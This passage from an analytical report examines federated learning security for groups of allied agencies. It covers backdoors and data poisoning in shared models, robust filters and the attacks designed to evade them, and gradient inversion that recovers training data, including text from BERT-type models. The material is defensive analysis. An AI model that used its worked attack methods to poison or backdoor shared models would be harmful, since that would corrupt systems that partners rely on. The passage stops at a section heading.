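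A more useful test would start with images the model already classifies correctly and change one feature at a time. If adding a marking to a tank makes the model classify it as a civilian lorry, the partner has found something to investigate. Testing 50 markings on 20 types of vehicle would take 1,000 images. Testing every pair of markings would take 24,500, without varying camouflage, weather or camera angle. The attacker could also choose a marking that no vehicle carries yet and paint it on when needed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the similar example of an unusual hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns.

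The partner could narrow the search by training a second model on its own data alone and looking at images that the two models classify differently. Many of these differences would have nothing to do with a backdoor, since the shared model should also have learned from the other allies' data. To identify the ones that a backdoor caused, the partner would need reliably labelled images of the vehicles in question, and the only ally that has them may be the one whose network the intruder controls. The partner could also add correctly labelled vehicles with many different markings to its own training data, which should weaken some backdoors during training.

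All of this requires access that the agreement would have to guarantee. The partner needs a copy of the model it can test privately and, ideally, a copy from each round, so it can find when a suspicious behaviour first appeared. It also needs to test the exact version it will deploy, because a backdoor planted in the final round does not have to survive further training.

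## Filtering out bad updates, and how well it works

Tests on a finished model can miss a backdoor, so partners also need to limit the harm that bad updates can do during training. Robust aggregation does this by replacing the weighted average with a rule that a minority of bad updates cannot easily control. One simple rule caps the length of each update. Others compare the updates and give little or no influence to those that differ sharply from the rest.

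### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five partners train a model with two weights. A, B, C and D are honest, and E is an attacker.

| Partner | Change to first weight | Change to second weight | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| E | −20 | 30 | 2,429 |

The four honest updates average (1.025, 2.025). With E included, the plain average is (−3.18, 7.62), so the first weight moves in the wrong direction and the second moves almost four times as far as it should.

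To compute the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator takes one weight at a time, sorts the five values and keeps the middle one. For the first weight, the sorted values are −20, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. For the second weight, it is 2.1. To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator drops the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, which gives (0.97, 2.1). Both results are close to the average of the honest partners' updates. Both rules count every partner equally, so a partner gains nothing by overstating its data size.

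In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues tested the two rules on a digit reader that 40 machines trained together. On two of the machines, they replaced every label y with 9 − y, so 0s were labelled as 9s and 1s as 8s. Plain averaging then reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% without the false labels. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which compares whole updates instead of single weights. If there are n partners and the group wants to withstand f attackers, the coordinator scores each update by adding up its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it. The coordinator then adopts the update with the lowest score as the result for the whole round.

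In the example, n is 5 and f is 1, so each update has two neighbours. A's neighbours are C and D, each at a squared distance of 0.05, which gives A the lowest score. The new model therefore uses only A's update.

Krum ignores distant updates because two attackers could otherwise work together. Suppose a coordinator chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If five honest partners send 1, one attacker sends 67 and a second sends 12, the average of all seven is 12. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the coordinator would choose the second attacker's update. Krum instead scores each update by its total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, of which there are three in this example. The honest updates score zero, so Krum chooses one of them.

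Krum adopts one partner's update, which wastes the others' work. MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, and with m = 4 it recovers the honest average in the example exactly. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum, and gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

Comparing whole updates can also miss a large change to a single weight. Suppose a model has a million weights, and honest updates typically differ by 0.001 in each, which makes a squared distance of 1. An attacker trains honestly and then changes one weight by 0.5, or 500 times the usual difference. The squared distance rises only to about 1.25, which ordinary variation between partners could hide. To catch this, a later rule called Bulyan uses Krum to select a group of updates, then trims extreme values within that group one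 weight at a time.

### How many attackers a group can withstand

Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires at least 2f + 3 partners. Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3, according to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021). These conditions give the following maximum numbers of attackers:

| Partners | Krum (original proof) | Bulyan | Fewer than half |
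|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 32 | 14 | 7 | 15 |

The last column gives the limit for any rule that uses only the updates. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this limit with a simple case. Half the participants report data that point to −1 and the other half to +1. If either half could be the honest one, the coordinator would need an answer close to both values, which is impossible.

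For three partners, such as the American weapons laboratories, Krum's original proof offers no protection against even one attacker. Bareilles and colleagues show that a slightly different version has a guarantee whenever honest partners are in the majority, but with three partners that guarantee is weak. They measure robustness with a coefficient κ*, which is the largest possible value of

‖result − honest average‖² / (mean squared distance of honest updates from their average)

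They prove that κ* is at least f / (n − 2f) for every rule, which is 1 for one attacker among three partners. In the worst case, the result is no closer to the honest average than either honest partner's own update, so combining the updates gains them nothing in that round. Krum could do worse, because its proven upper limit is about 5.8(n − f) / (n − 2f), or 11.7 for three partners, which would allow an error 3.4 times as large (the square root of 11.7). For one attacker among five, the upper limit is 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for MultiKrum.

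Fourteen attackers among thirty-two, the number of NATO members, sounds more reassuring. But Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are independent samples from one distribution, as if all partners drew their data from the same pool. The typical distance between an honest update and the true one (the update that unlimited data would give) must be smaller than the length of the true update divided by

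η(n, f) = √( 2 ( n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

For one attacker among five, η is about 4.2. For fourteen among thirty-two, it is about 60, so honest updates must typically differ from the true one by less than 2% of its length. National agencies with different sensors and different adversaries are very unlikely to agree that closely. Larger batches reduce random error but not real differences in the data. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, because the true update shrinks as the model approaches its best settings.

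Yin and colleagues likewise assume identically distributed data and a minority of attackers. Their theorem for the median also requires far more participants than the model has weights, which no group of institutions could satisfy for a modern network. For the trimmed mean, the proven error limit grows with the number of weights instead. The rules can still work where the theorems do not apply, as they did for their digit reader, which had about 7,850 weights and only 40 machines. But if a partner cites a proof as evidence that a large shared model is safe, the proof probably does not cover that model.

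The number f has to include every participant whose update might be bad, which means counting honest partners with hacked computers or poisoned data as well as hostile governments. An intruder who gets into three of ten allied networks reaches the limit Krum can tolerate, as does a data supplier who sells the same false examples to three agencies. Blanchard and colleagues also assume a reliable coordinator, so their guarantee offers no protection if an attacker controls the coordinator.

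Krum and the trimmed mean require the partners to choose f before training, but the median does not. If f is too low, the guarantee does not apply, and if it is too high, the partners throw away more honest work.

### The honest partner who looks like an attacker

Suppose E is honest and is the only partner that has observed a new type of missile. The second weight helps the model recognise that missile, so E sends (1.0, 9.0). The median for the second weight is still 2.1, as it was when E sent 30, and Krum still adopts A's update. The shared model learns almost nothing about the missile, even though E's observations may have been the main reason the other four worked with E.

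Researchers designed the rules to behave this way. The published version of the Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017), lists "biases in local datasets" among the failures to withstand, alongside software bugs and attackers. That makes sense for a company whose machines all process samples of the same data. Allies, however, usually collaborate because their data differ, and the filters suit them best when their data are similar and they have least to learn from each other.

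An honest outlier also weakens the group's defence against attackers. If one of five partners has unusual data and another is malicious, only three send similar updates, but Krum's guarantee against one attacker requires four.

A filter can also make the opposite error and admit an attacker. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that honest updates may be scattered while coordinated malicious ones form a tight group, which a filter can mistake for the honest majority.

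Zhang and colleagues try to keep honest outliers. Their coordinator reduces each update to two numbers, chosen to show the largest differences between participants, and uses a few participants it knows to be honest to decide how far apart honest updates can lie. It groups nearby updates, then generates artificial ones around the edge of the honest group. If these connect the group to an outlier, the coordinator keeps the outlier; it excludes updates that remain isolated. The method could therefore help a partner whose data are somewhat unusual, but if only one partner has seen a new missile, its update may be too far from the group to connect. The coordinator must also know at least two honest participants in advance, and in an alliance these may simply be the ones it already trusts.

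A small group could use a filter to flag unusual updates and let people decide what to do with them. When E's update stands out, the coordinator could hold it back and ask E what changed. E might explain that it has collected images of a new missile and show a few of them. But the images could reveal how E obtained them, and a malicious partner could give the same explanation. The others could check E's explanation if one of them had independent images of the missile, but then E would no longer be the only partner to have seen it. Otherwise they have to decide how far to trust E, even though the filter was meant to make that unnecessary.

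### Attacks designed to pass the filters

Researchers soon designed attacks for particular rules. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) treats the attack as an optimisation problem and applies this approach to four robust rules. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the most harmful update that the coordinator will still select.

In the example, E could send (0.81, 2.1), which is almost the same as C's update. The two closest neighbours of E's update are then those from C and A, its score is about 0.046, and no other update scores lower, so Krum adopts it. The first weight moves by 0.81, about a fifth less than the honest average of 1.025, and E can repeat the attack in the next round. E has much less influence than it had over the plain average, but Krum now selects E's update every time.

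Fang and colleagues assumed that attackers cooperate, sharing their data and updates. They took two defences against false training data and adapted them to the new attacks. One worked in some cases, but in others neither was good enough.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's Min-Max attack (2021) does not need to be tailored to one rule. As Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, the attacker finds the largest distance between any two honest updates, then moves its own update in a harmful direction until its distance from the farthest honest one reaches that limit. In the example, B and C are farthest apart, at a distance of 0.5, so the attacker's update may lie up to 0.5 from any honest one. More varied data among allies gives the attacker more room, because the honest updates lie farther apart. If they lay ten times as far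 apart, the attacker could go ten times as far.

Many robust rules limit how far the result can be from the honest average but don't ensure that it points the same way. Another attack, Fall of Empires (2019), exploits this by having attackers send the honest average multiplied by a negative number. This reversed update may stand out early in training, when honest updates are large and point the same way. Later, honest updates are small and scattered, so a small reversed update can lie among them. Li and colleagues report in *GuardFed* that Fall of Empires bypassed many defences and reduced model performance by up to 20%.

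These attacks can defeat a filter, but the attacker usually needs good information. To use Min-Max precisely, for instance, an attacker must know the honest updates before sending its own. A partner normally sees only the combined model, so it would have to estimate the others' updates from its own data and earlier rounds. An intruder in the coordinator's system could read them directly.

### Filters that use trusted data

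A coordinator with trustworthy data of its own doesn't have to rely on an honest majority. In *FLTrust*, the coordinator collects a small clean dataset and uses it to compute its own update in every round. It then gives less weight to participants' updates that point in a different direction from its own. In tests on six datasets, including attacks designed to defeat the method, the resulting models were as good as those that plain averaging produced without an attack. This held even when a large fraction of participants were malicious.

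Bant, a newer filter, tests whether each update reduces the model's error on the trusted data. It also keeps a score of each participant's past behaviour, so one bad round does not ruin an honest participant's standing. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), published by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of Bant's developers work, says that Bant needs only one reliable participant. In a test on heart recordings where 60% of participants trained on randomly changed labels, Bant scored 0.956 out of 1 on a measure of balanced accuracy, compared with 0.014 for Zeno, an earlier filter that also uses trusted data.

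Both results are consistent with the proof that no rule can withstand an attack by half the participants. In that proof, the coordinator cannot tell which half is honest. A trusted dataset supplies that information, if it really is trustworthy and resembles the data honest partners hold.

For a group of states, someone has to supply that dataset, and every obvious candidate creates a problem:

- The coordinating state could use its own records. Its view of the world would then become the standard for everyone else's, and a partner with different adversaries might lose influence for that reason alone.
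- Every partner could contribute some examples. An attacker could contribute false ones, and the partners would have to share data that they chose federated learning to keep at home.
- The group could use public or unclassified data. These would be easy to share and inspect but are least likely to include the rare threats that matter most.

Li and colleagues' GuardFed enlarges a small clean dataset by generating artificial examples from it. This reduces how much data somebody must release, but the generated examples are unlikely to show a threat missing from the originals, so an honest partner that has seen something new could still score badly.

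Trusted data also give little protection against backdoors, because Bant's test would miss a backdoor unless the trusted data contained its trigger. A score based on past behaviour could help a patient attacker. Zhang and colleagues warn that malicious participants may alternate between honest and poisoned updates to earn trust, and a partner that takes part in every round could behave well until the last round and then send a poisoned update.

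### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Many researchers gave their simulated attackers advantages that would be hard to obtain in practice. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues raised this objection in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), which questions how well poisoning research applies to working systems. Two of its authors had designed Min-Max. Part of the paper's argument is that an attacker who wants a large share of a phone network has to break into a great many phones.

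Chen and colleagues studied the question in 2026 with a testing system called TFLlib. They criticise earlier work for assuming that 20% to 50% of participants were malicious and that attackers could choose when to take part. They calculate that if a system picks 10 of 100 participants at random each round, 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious for at least four malicious participants to be picked in 99% of rounds. A given participant has a 0.001% chance of being picked five times in a row.

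Chen and colleagues used this random selection in their own tests, with 1% to 10% of participants malicious. They ran 2,000 rounds for images and 500 for text and tables, using plain averaging without a filter. Participants had different kinds of data, varying computing power and unreliable connections. The researchers judged each backdoor by its average success over the last tenth of the rounds, because success in the final round alone could be a fluke.

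Under idealised conditions, several attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the six datasets. Under more realistic conditions, results varied widely. On hospital discharge records, Wang and colleagues' attack on rare inputs remained effective, while model replacement and two other attacks did much worse. On shopping records, one attack succeeded at a particular share of malicious participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which would have exposed the attacker. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

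Chen and colleagues say they studied networks of consumer devices, and much of the reassurance in their results depends on that setting. One attacker among 100 participants takes part in a tenth of the rounds, so its chance of taking part in five consecutive rounds is 0.001%. Even with ten attackers, about a third of rounds would include none. In a group of ten institutions that all take part every time, one attacker is present in every round. It also makes up 10% of the group, the highest share that Chen and colleagues tested. Among three institutions, it makes up 33%.

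The difficulty of an attack also changes when the participants are agencies rather than phones. An attacker must break into 10,000 phones to control 1% of a million, but could control one of five agencies by breaking into one network or recruiting one well-placed employee. Agencies defend themselves far better than phone owners do, but foreign intelligence services have the money and patience to try, and one success may be enough for them.

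Some findings about phones probably carry over to institutions. Differences in data can make a backdoor unreliable there too, and an attack that ruins ordinary accuracy will attract attention anywhere. But averaging a backdoor's success over the last tenth of the rounds could mislead a group that deploys the final model, since the attacker needs the backdoor to work only in that version.

TFLlib's results also do not show how well filters work, because Chen and colleagues left filters out to measure the attacks alone. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, only three listed a robust filtering rule such as Krum or Bulyan. One of the three was Flower, which the American weapons laboratories had evaluated.

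For a handful of institutions facing a state attacker, the older tests with 20% or more malicious participants therefore use a more realistic share of attackers, since one hostile member in a group of five is already 20%. But those tests often involve many more participants, and a filter that works with 20 attackers among 100 may behave differently with one among five.

### The benchmark under way in Belfast

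Researchers at Queen's University Belfast are building a benchmark for the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) that could settle some of these questions. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani write in *Federated Learning Security* that it will simulate poisoning and backdoor attacks against a range of aggregation rules, so that organisations can compare defences before choosing one. The rules they discuss include the median, trimmed mean, Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan.

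The benchmark will measure the model's overall accuracy, the success rate of targeted attacks and the proportion of malicious contributions that influence the model. When an attack fails, the last measure would help to show whether the filter blocked the malicious updates or they entered the model but had little effect. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani do not list the proportion of honest contributions that the filter excludes, which would show how much the filter disadvantages unusual partners.

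They intend to include attacks that imitate legitimate updates, because many filters rely on malicious updates looking different from the rest. But their main setting is a network of many small devices, such as sensors and phones. For national use, the most informative addition would be a run with three to ten participants, all present in every round, with one controlled by a patient attacker and another holding rare but genuine data.

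## Hiding updates from the coordinator

Most robust filters need a coordinator that can read each participant's update. Participants have good reason to object, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Two Swedish healthcare providers faced this problem when training a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sweden's privacy regulator reviewed the project and concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract with some effort. The providers did not extend the project. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risk properly.

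### How an update reveals data

A simple model might predict a number from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, by computing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A training step shifts the weights w₁, w₂ and b in proportion to their gradients, which measure how much the model's error changes as each weight changes. If the prediction is too high by e, the gradients (for half the squared error) are e × x₁, e × x₂ and e.

Suppose a participant trains on one example with measurements 3 and 4, and the prediction is too high by 2. The gradients are 6, 8 and 2. Anyone who sees them can divide 6 and 8 by 2 to recover the measurements. If the participant also trains on an example with measurements 1 and 10, for which the prediction is too low by 1, the gradients add up to 5, −2 and 1. Dividing the first two by the third now gives 5 and −2, which matches neither example.

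Larger models need a search instead of a division. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an attacker could recover images pixel by pixel and text token by token, at a time when many people thought gradients were safe to share. The attacker starts with random data, calculates the gradients that this data would produce, and keeps adjusting the data until those gradients match the real ones. In symbols, the attacker looks for the input x and label y that minimise

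d( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x\*, y\*) )

where x\* and y\* are the participant's real data, ∇L is the gradient of the model's error and d measures the distance between two gradients. Researchers call this gradient inversion.

### When gradient inversion works

How much an update reveals depends on the data, the model and how the participant trains. For images, the outlook for participants has improved since 2019. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the attacker's error. Part of that limit grows with the square root of the number of images in a batch and of their resolution. The proof assumes a much simpler search than an attacker would face with a real network, but the paper's experiments showed the same trend. Inversion also became harder as the model improved and when participants took several training steps before sending an update.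 *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a defence, likewise concludes that most of the danger lies in the first few passes over the data.

Valadi and colleagues tested modern image classifiers and three object detectors against a passive coordinator, which follows the rules but studies what it receives. Only the smallest detector leaked its images, and only when participants trained it in a mode normally used to run a finished model. They conclude that reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern systems, even from an update based on one image. Most of them work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. However, they made the attack easier by supplying the correct labels.

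Their conclusion also excludes attackers who already have a model trained on similar images. That is reasonable when a cloud company coordinates hospitals, but less so among defence agencies, where the coordinator may have its own archive of images of the same kinds of vehicle.

Training only an adapter does not reliably prevent leakage. Guo and colleagues recovered small images from adapter updates but failed with large ones. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) then improved an existing attack on adapted image models. With four images in a batch, the similarity between recovered and original images rose from 0.126 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 means identical. The improvement was smaller with batches of 16 or 32.

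Text was once harder to recover than images, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a word outright. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets around this by alternating between searching for the right words and searching for their order. It recovered up to 92.9% of the text used to train BERT-type models, and was also tested on batches of up to 128 passages. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on newer models, including Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. On models that read a whole passage at once, the recovered text scored 60% for word overlap with the original in batches of up to 16 passages.

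These attacks on text also assume a passive coordinator. Most attacks on language models assume that participants train all the weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) calls this assumption unrepresentative because groups now usually train adapters.

A malicious coordinator can alter the model so that participants' updates reveal more about their data. Guo and colleagues found these attacks effective but easy to detect, and recommend that participants check every model they receive before training it. An institution with its own engineers could make these checks more easily than a phone owner.

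According to *SPEAR++* (2025), how much real systems leak "remains in dispute", partly because most attacks come without guarantees and researchers must test each new system separately. *SPEAR++* can handle batches ten times larger than the attack it builds on can. Improving attacks should worry a state more than a retailer, because a coordinator can store today's updates and try better attacks on them in ten years, when some of the state's records may still be secret.

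### Finding out whether a record was used

An attacker who already has a particular record may be able to use membership inference to find out whether it was in the training data, without reconstructing anything. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Find a Scapegoat* that a malicious participant can do this to the others by sending crafted updates and watching how the shared model responds. The researchers found that these updates got past every robust filter they tested, and their own defence only partly reduced the attack's success.

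In intelligence work, revealing only whether a model trained on a particular document can do serious damage. A government that suspects a leak could plant a distinctive false report where only one official would see it. If the foreign model later shows signs of having trained on that report, the government has found the leak without needing to recover any text from the other side's files.

### Masks that cancel

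Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the coordinator the sum of the updates but no single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known version, which was designed for phones. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One adds the mask to their update and the other subtracts it from theirs.

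Suppose A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 4, and B and C on 11.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 4 | 29 |
| B | 7 | − 20 + 11 | −2 |
| C | 9 | − 4 − 11 | −6 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The coordinator sees 29, −2 and −6, from which it can learn little about the individual updates. But each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the total is correct.

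Real protocols also make the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a masked number gives no clue to the original. With a limit of 100, the participants send 29, 98 and 94. These add up to 221, which wraps around to 21. A model with a billion weights needs a billion masks for each pair of participants, so each pair agrees on a short secret seed and both participants generate the same list of masks from it.

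If C's connection fails before it sends anything, the coordinator has 29 and −2, which add up to 27 instead of 12. The extra 15 is the sum of C's masks, 4 and 11. To prepare for this, each participant splits its secrets into pieces and gives the pieces to the others. If enough of them supply their pieces of C's secrets, the coordinator can work out C's masks and subtract them.

This repair could let a dishonest coordinator discover C's update. The coordinator could receive −6 from C, claim that C had dropped out, collect the 15 and add the two numbers to get 9. *FederBoost* (2020), which describes a system for organisations that train decision-tree models together, explains how Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this. Each participant adds another mask of its own and shares pieces of that mask too. The others will help to remove either C's paired masks or C's own mask, but never both.

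*FederBoost* leaves out this machinery because it assumes that large organisations do not drop out partway through. Carlson reports that long runs still fail at the American weapons laboratories, which suggests otherwise.

### Why small groups hide less

Two participants cannot hide their updates from each other in this way. Each receives the new model, works out the total change and subtracts its own update, which leaves the other's. With three participants, any two who cooperate can expose the third. If A's update is 5, B's is 7 and the total is 21, A and B can subtract their combined 12 from 21 to find C's 9. The protocol hides an honest participant's update only by mixing it with the updates of other honest participants.

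If the weapons laboratories used secure aggregation, Sandia would still learn the sum of the other two laboratories' updates, because it is both coordinator and participant. Either of those laboratories could then help Sandia work out the other's update. In an alliance of ten states, seven states working together would learn only the sum of the other three states' updates, but a small state might reasonably worry about being one of those three.

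Even a participant who works alone can sometimes recover text from the sum. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, start with the same subtraction. If c participants took part, G is their average gradient and Gₐ is the attacker's own, then the average for everyone else is

R = (cG − Gₐ) / (c − 1)

In many models, the attacker can tell from R which words the others used, because training changes the input weights only for words that appear in the data. The attacker builds likely sentences from these words and calculates the gradient that each sentence would produce. If that gradient fits R, the sentence was probably in the data. The attacker then subtracts that sentence's contribution from R and searches again, since the remaining sentences are now easier to find.

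In one test, the remainder came from 128 short sentences held by four other participants. The first search found 51 of them, and repeated subtraction raised the total to 100, with no false positives. Secure aggregation would not have stopped this, because the attacker used only the combined model that every participant receives.

The attack works best on models whose layers have an uncommon internal arrangement, and is less precise on the more usual kind. Shrikanth and colleagues claim perfect precision, but on longer emails only two-thirds of the sentences the attack returned were real. Recovery also falls towards zero as the amount of text grows. Their largest test combined 65,536 tokens. In the weapons laboratories' planned test on public papers, each laboratory's update would have covered about 170 million tokens per round, more than 2,000 times as many. Agencies that adapt a model to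 a few hundred short reports would be at much greater risk.

*ACCESS-FL* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of secure aggregation in which leakage through the sum fell with more participants and rose with more rounds of training. Both effects put groups of institutions at a disadvantage, since they have few members and most members take part in every round.

### The coordinator can no longer inspect

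Hiding the updates also hides poisoned ones. Suppose C sends −200 instead of 9, with the same masks. The coordinator finds a total of −188 and can tell that something is wrong, but not who caused it. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and a cap on each update's length all need the separate values. *SAFELearning* (2021), a design for detecting backdoors under secure aggregation, warns that ordinary masking lets an attacker submit any parameters at all. Martinez del Rincon and Alouani describe this as a conflict between privacy and integrity.

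The loss of evidence also weakens contracts. A hospital group can threaten to expel or sue a member that sends poisoned updates, but only if it can identify that member. If every update is hidden, the honest members come under suspicion too.

As a compromise, the group could divide its members at random into subgroups and let the coordinator compare the subgroups' totals. With 1,000 phones in subgroups of 20, the coordinator would have 50 totals to compare, and each phone's update would still be hidden among 19 others. With six agencies in pairs, it would have only three totals, and each agency's update would be hidden behind just one other.

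### Proving facts about a hidden update

Zero-knowledge proofs let the coordinator check an update without reading it. Three systems published between 2021 and 2023, RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN, combine such proofs with secure aggregation. In RoFL, each participant first commits to its update, which locks it in without revealing it. The participant then proves that the committed update is no longer than the agreed cap and that it is the same update it masked. The coordinator rejects any participant whose proof fails.

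ACORN also checks that updates stay within size limits. EIFFeL allows a wider range of tests, such as whether an update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference, and has the participants check pieces of each other's updates. These checks restore some of the oversight lost through secure aggregation, because a participant that breaks the rule can be detected even though the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates.

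Processing time depends heavily on the size of the update. EIFFeL reports training a small digit-recognition model with 100 participants, a tenth of them malicious, in 2.4 seconds per round. ACORN reports that a participant could process an update of 250,000 numbers in under 80 seconds. If processing time grew in proportion to size, an adapter with 20 million weights would take a little under two hours, which would be manageable for a group of agencies. A full model with 7 billion weights would take 26 days per round. More processors would shorten both times, but these figures suggest that the method suits adapters far better than whole models.

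A proof of size also leaves most poisoning attacks possible. If the cap is 10, C can send −10, truthfully prove that it is within the cap, and reduce the total from 21 to 2. C's proof would also pass if it had trained honestly on false data. Proofs of size therefore limit hidden updates about as well as a cap limits visible ones. Proving that a participant ran the whole training program correctly would rule out updates that no dataset could produce, but it would take much more computation.

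Secure hardware can also filter updates without revealing them, by running the filtering code in a part of the processor that the coordinator's staff cannot read.

### A published scheme that leaked

Some designs divide the coordinator's job between two servers and assume that their owners will not conspire. In ShieldFL, one such scheme, participants encrypt their updates and each server holds half of the key. To find poisoned updates, the servers compare the direction of each update with that of the previous round's combined update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the comparison itself reveals the updates.

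Server 1 adds random noise to the encrypted numbers before server 2 decrypts them. But for each comparison, it adds the same noise to the update and to the previous combined update. Suppose A's update is 5, the previous combined update was 6 and the noise is 40. Server 2 decrypts 45 and 46, and can subtract one from the other to find that A's update is 1 less than the previous combined update. It can do the same for B and C and find differences of +1 and +3. Every participant knows the previous combined update, so if any of them tells server 2 that it was 6, server 2 can calculate all three updates.

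Wu and colleagues say that using different noise for each number would not have solved the problem, because the comparison would then give the wrong answer. This appears to be mistaken. The comparison multiplies the two numbers, and in the example the correct product is 5 × 6 = 30. With noise of 3 added to the 5 and 10 added to the 6, server 2 would multiply 8 by 16 and get 128. Server 1, which has to remove the noise in the original scheme too, has both noise values, so it can subtract 10 × 5, 3 × 6 and 3 × 10, which leaves 30. It can do this without decrypting the 5 or the 6, because ShieldFL's encryption lets it multiply encrypted numbers by known ones and add the results.

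Wu and colleagues' own replacement adds noise to the results of calculations rather than to the inputs. It may well be sound, but it relies on a separate key centre that issues everyone's keys, so the partners would have to agree on who runs that centre. If one server cheats, the scheme still protects the updates but cannot guarantee a correct result. Wu and colleagues also cite analyses that found leaks in PEFL and LSFL, two other two-server schemes.

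ShieldFL was designed to provide both privacy and protection from poisoning, and the flaw was in the step that joined the two. A government that wants to use such a scheme should have its own cryptographers examine the complete protocol, even if every component is well known. Publishing the design would also help, since outsiders can look for errors without seeing any secret data.

### What differential privacy adds

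Secure aggregation protects updates on their way to the coordinator, but the finished model may still reveal training data. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) calls these two concerns input privacy and output privacy, and describes differential privacy as the most comprehensive way to achieve output privacy.

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

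P[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × P[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ

where M is the training method, ε sets how far the probabilities may differ, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain report was in the training data. If ε is 0.1, studying the model can raise that estimate to about 52% at most. If ε is 1, the limit is 73%, and if it is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all. A partner that promises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little.

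Developers usually achieve differential privacy in training by capping each contribution and adding random noise. *FPLIER* (2026), which presents a tool for joint biomedical analysis, explains that secure aggregation and differential privacy complement each other. However, the tool's developers used only secure aggregation and looked for settings that seemed safe in their tests.

Such tests can mislead because noise that stops one attack may not stop another, whereas a formal guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried stopped their attack from recovering any of 100 sentences exactly, while capping the gradients made no difference. In Kalikman and colleagues' tests, a coordinator that saw each participant's gradients separately still reconstructed text with more than 70% word overlap at some noise levels that defeated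 an older attack.

### The price in accuracy

The noise required depends on whether the group wants to hide a single record or a participant's entire contribution. Suppose it wants to hide the entire contribution. It caps each update's length at 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight in the sum. It then divides by the number of participants. For a model with a million weights, the total length of the noise compares with the longest permitted update as follows:

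| Participants | Noise per weight in the average | Total length of the noise | Longest permitted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 333 | 1 |

This noise would have little effect on a model trained across a million phones, but with only three agencies it would make up most of the combined update. Some of it would average out over many rounds, but not enough for the agencies to expect a useful model.

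An institution needs much less noise to hide a single record, because each record changes an average over, say, a million records very little. But states often want to conceal a fact that many records share. The protection weakens as related records accumulate, because for k records the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With an ε of 0.1, a single satellite image is well protected. For 100 images of the same secret site, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee does almost nothing to hide that the agency has been watching the site.

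The definition also limits what the model can learn from rare examples, such as the only photograph of a new missile, because the model must come out almost the same with or without any one record.

### What the noise does to poisoning

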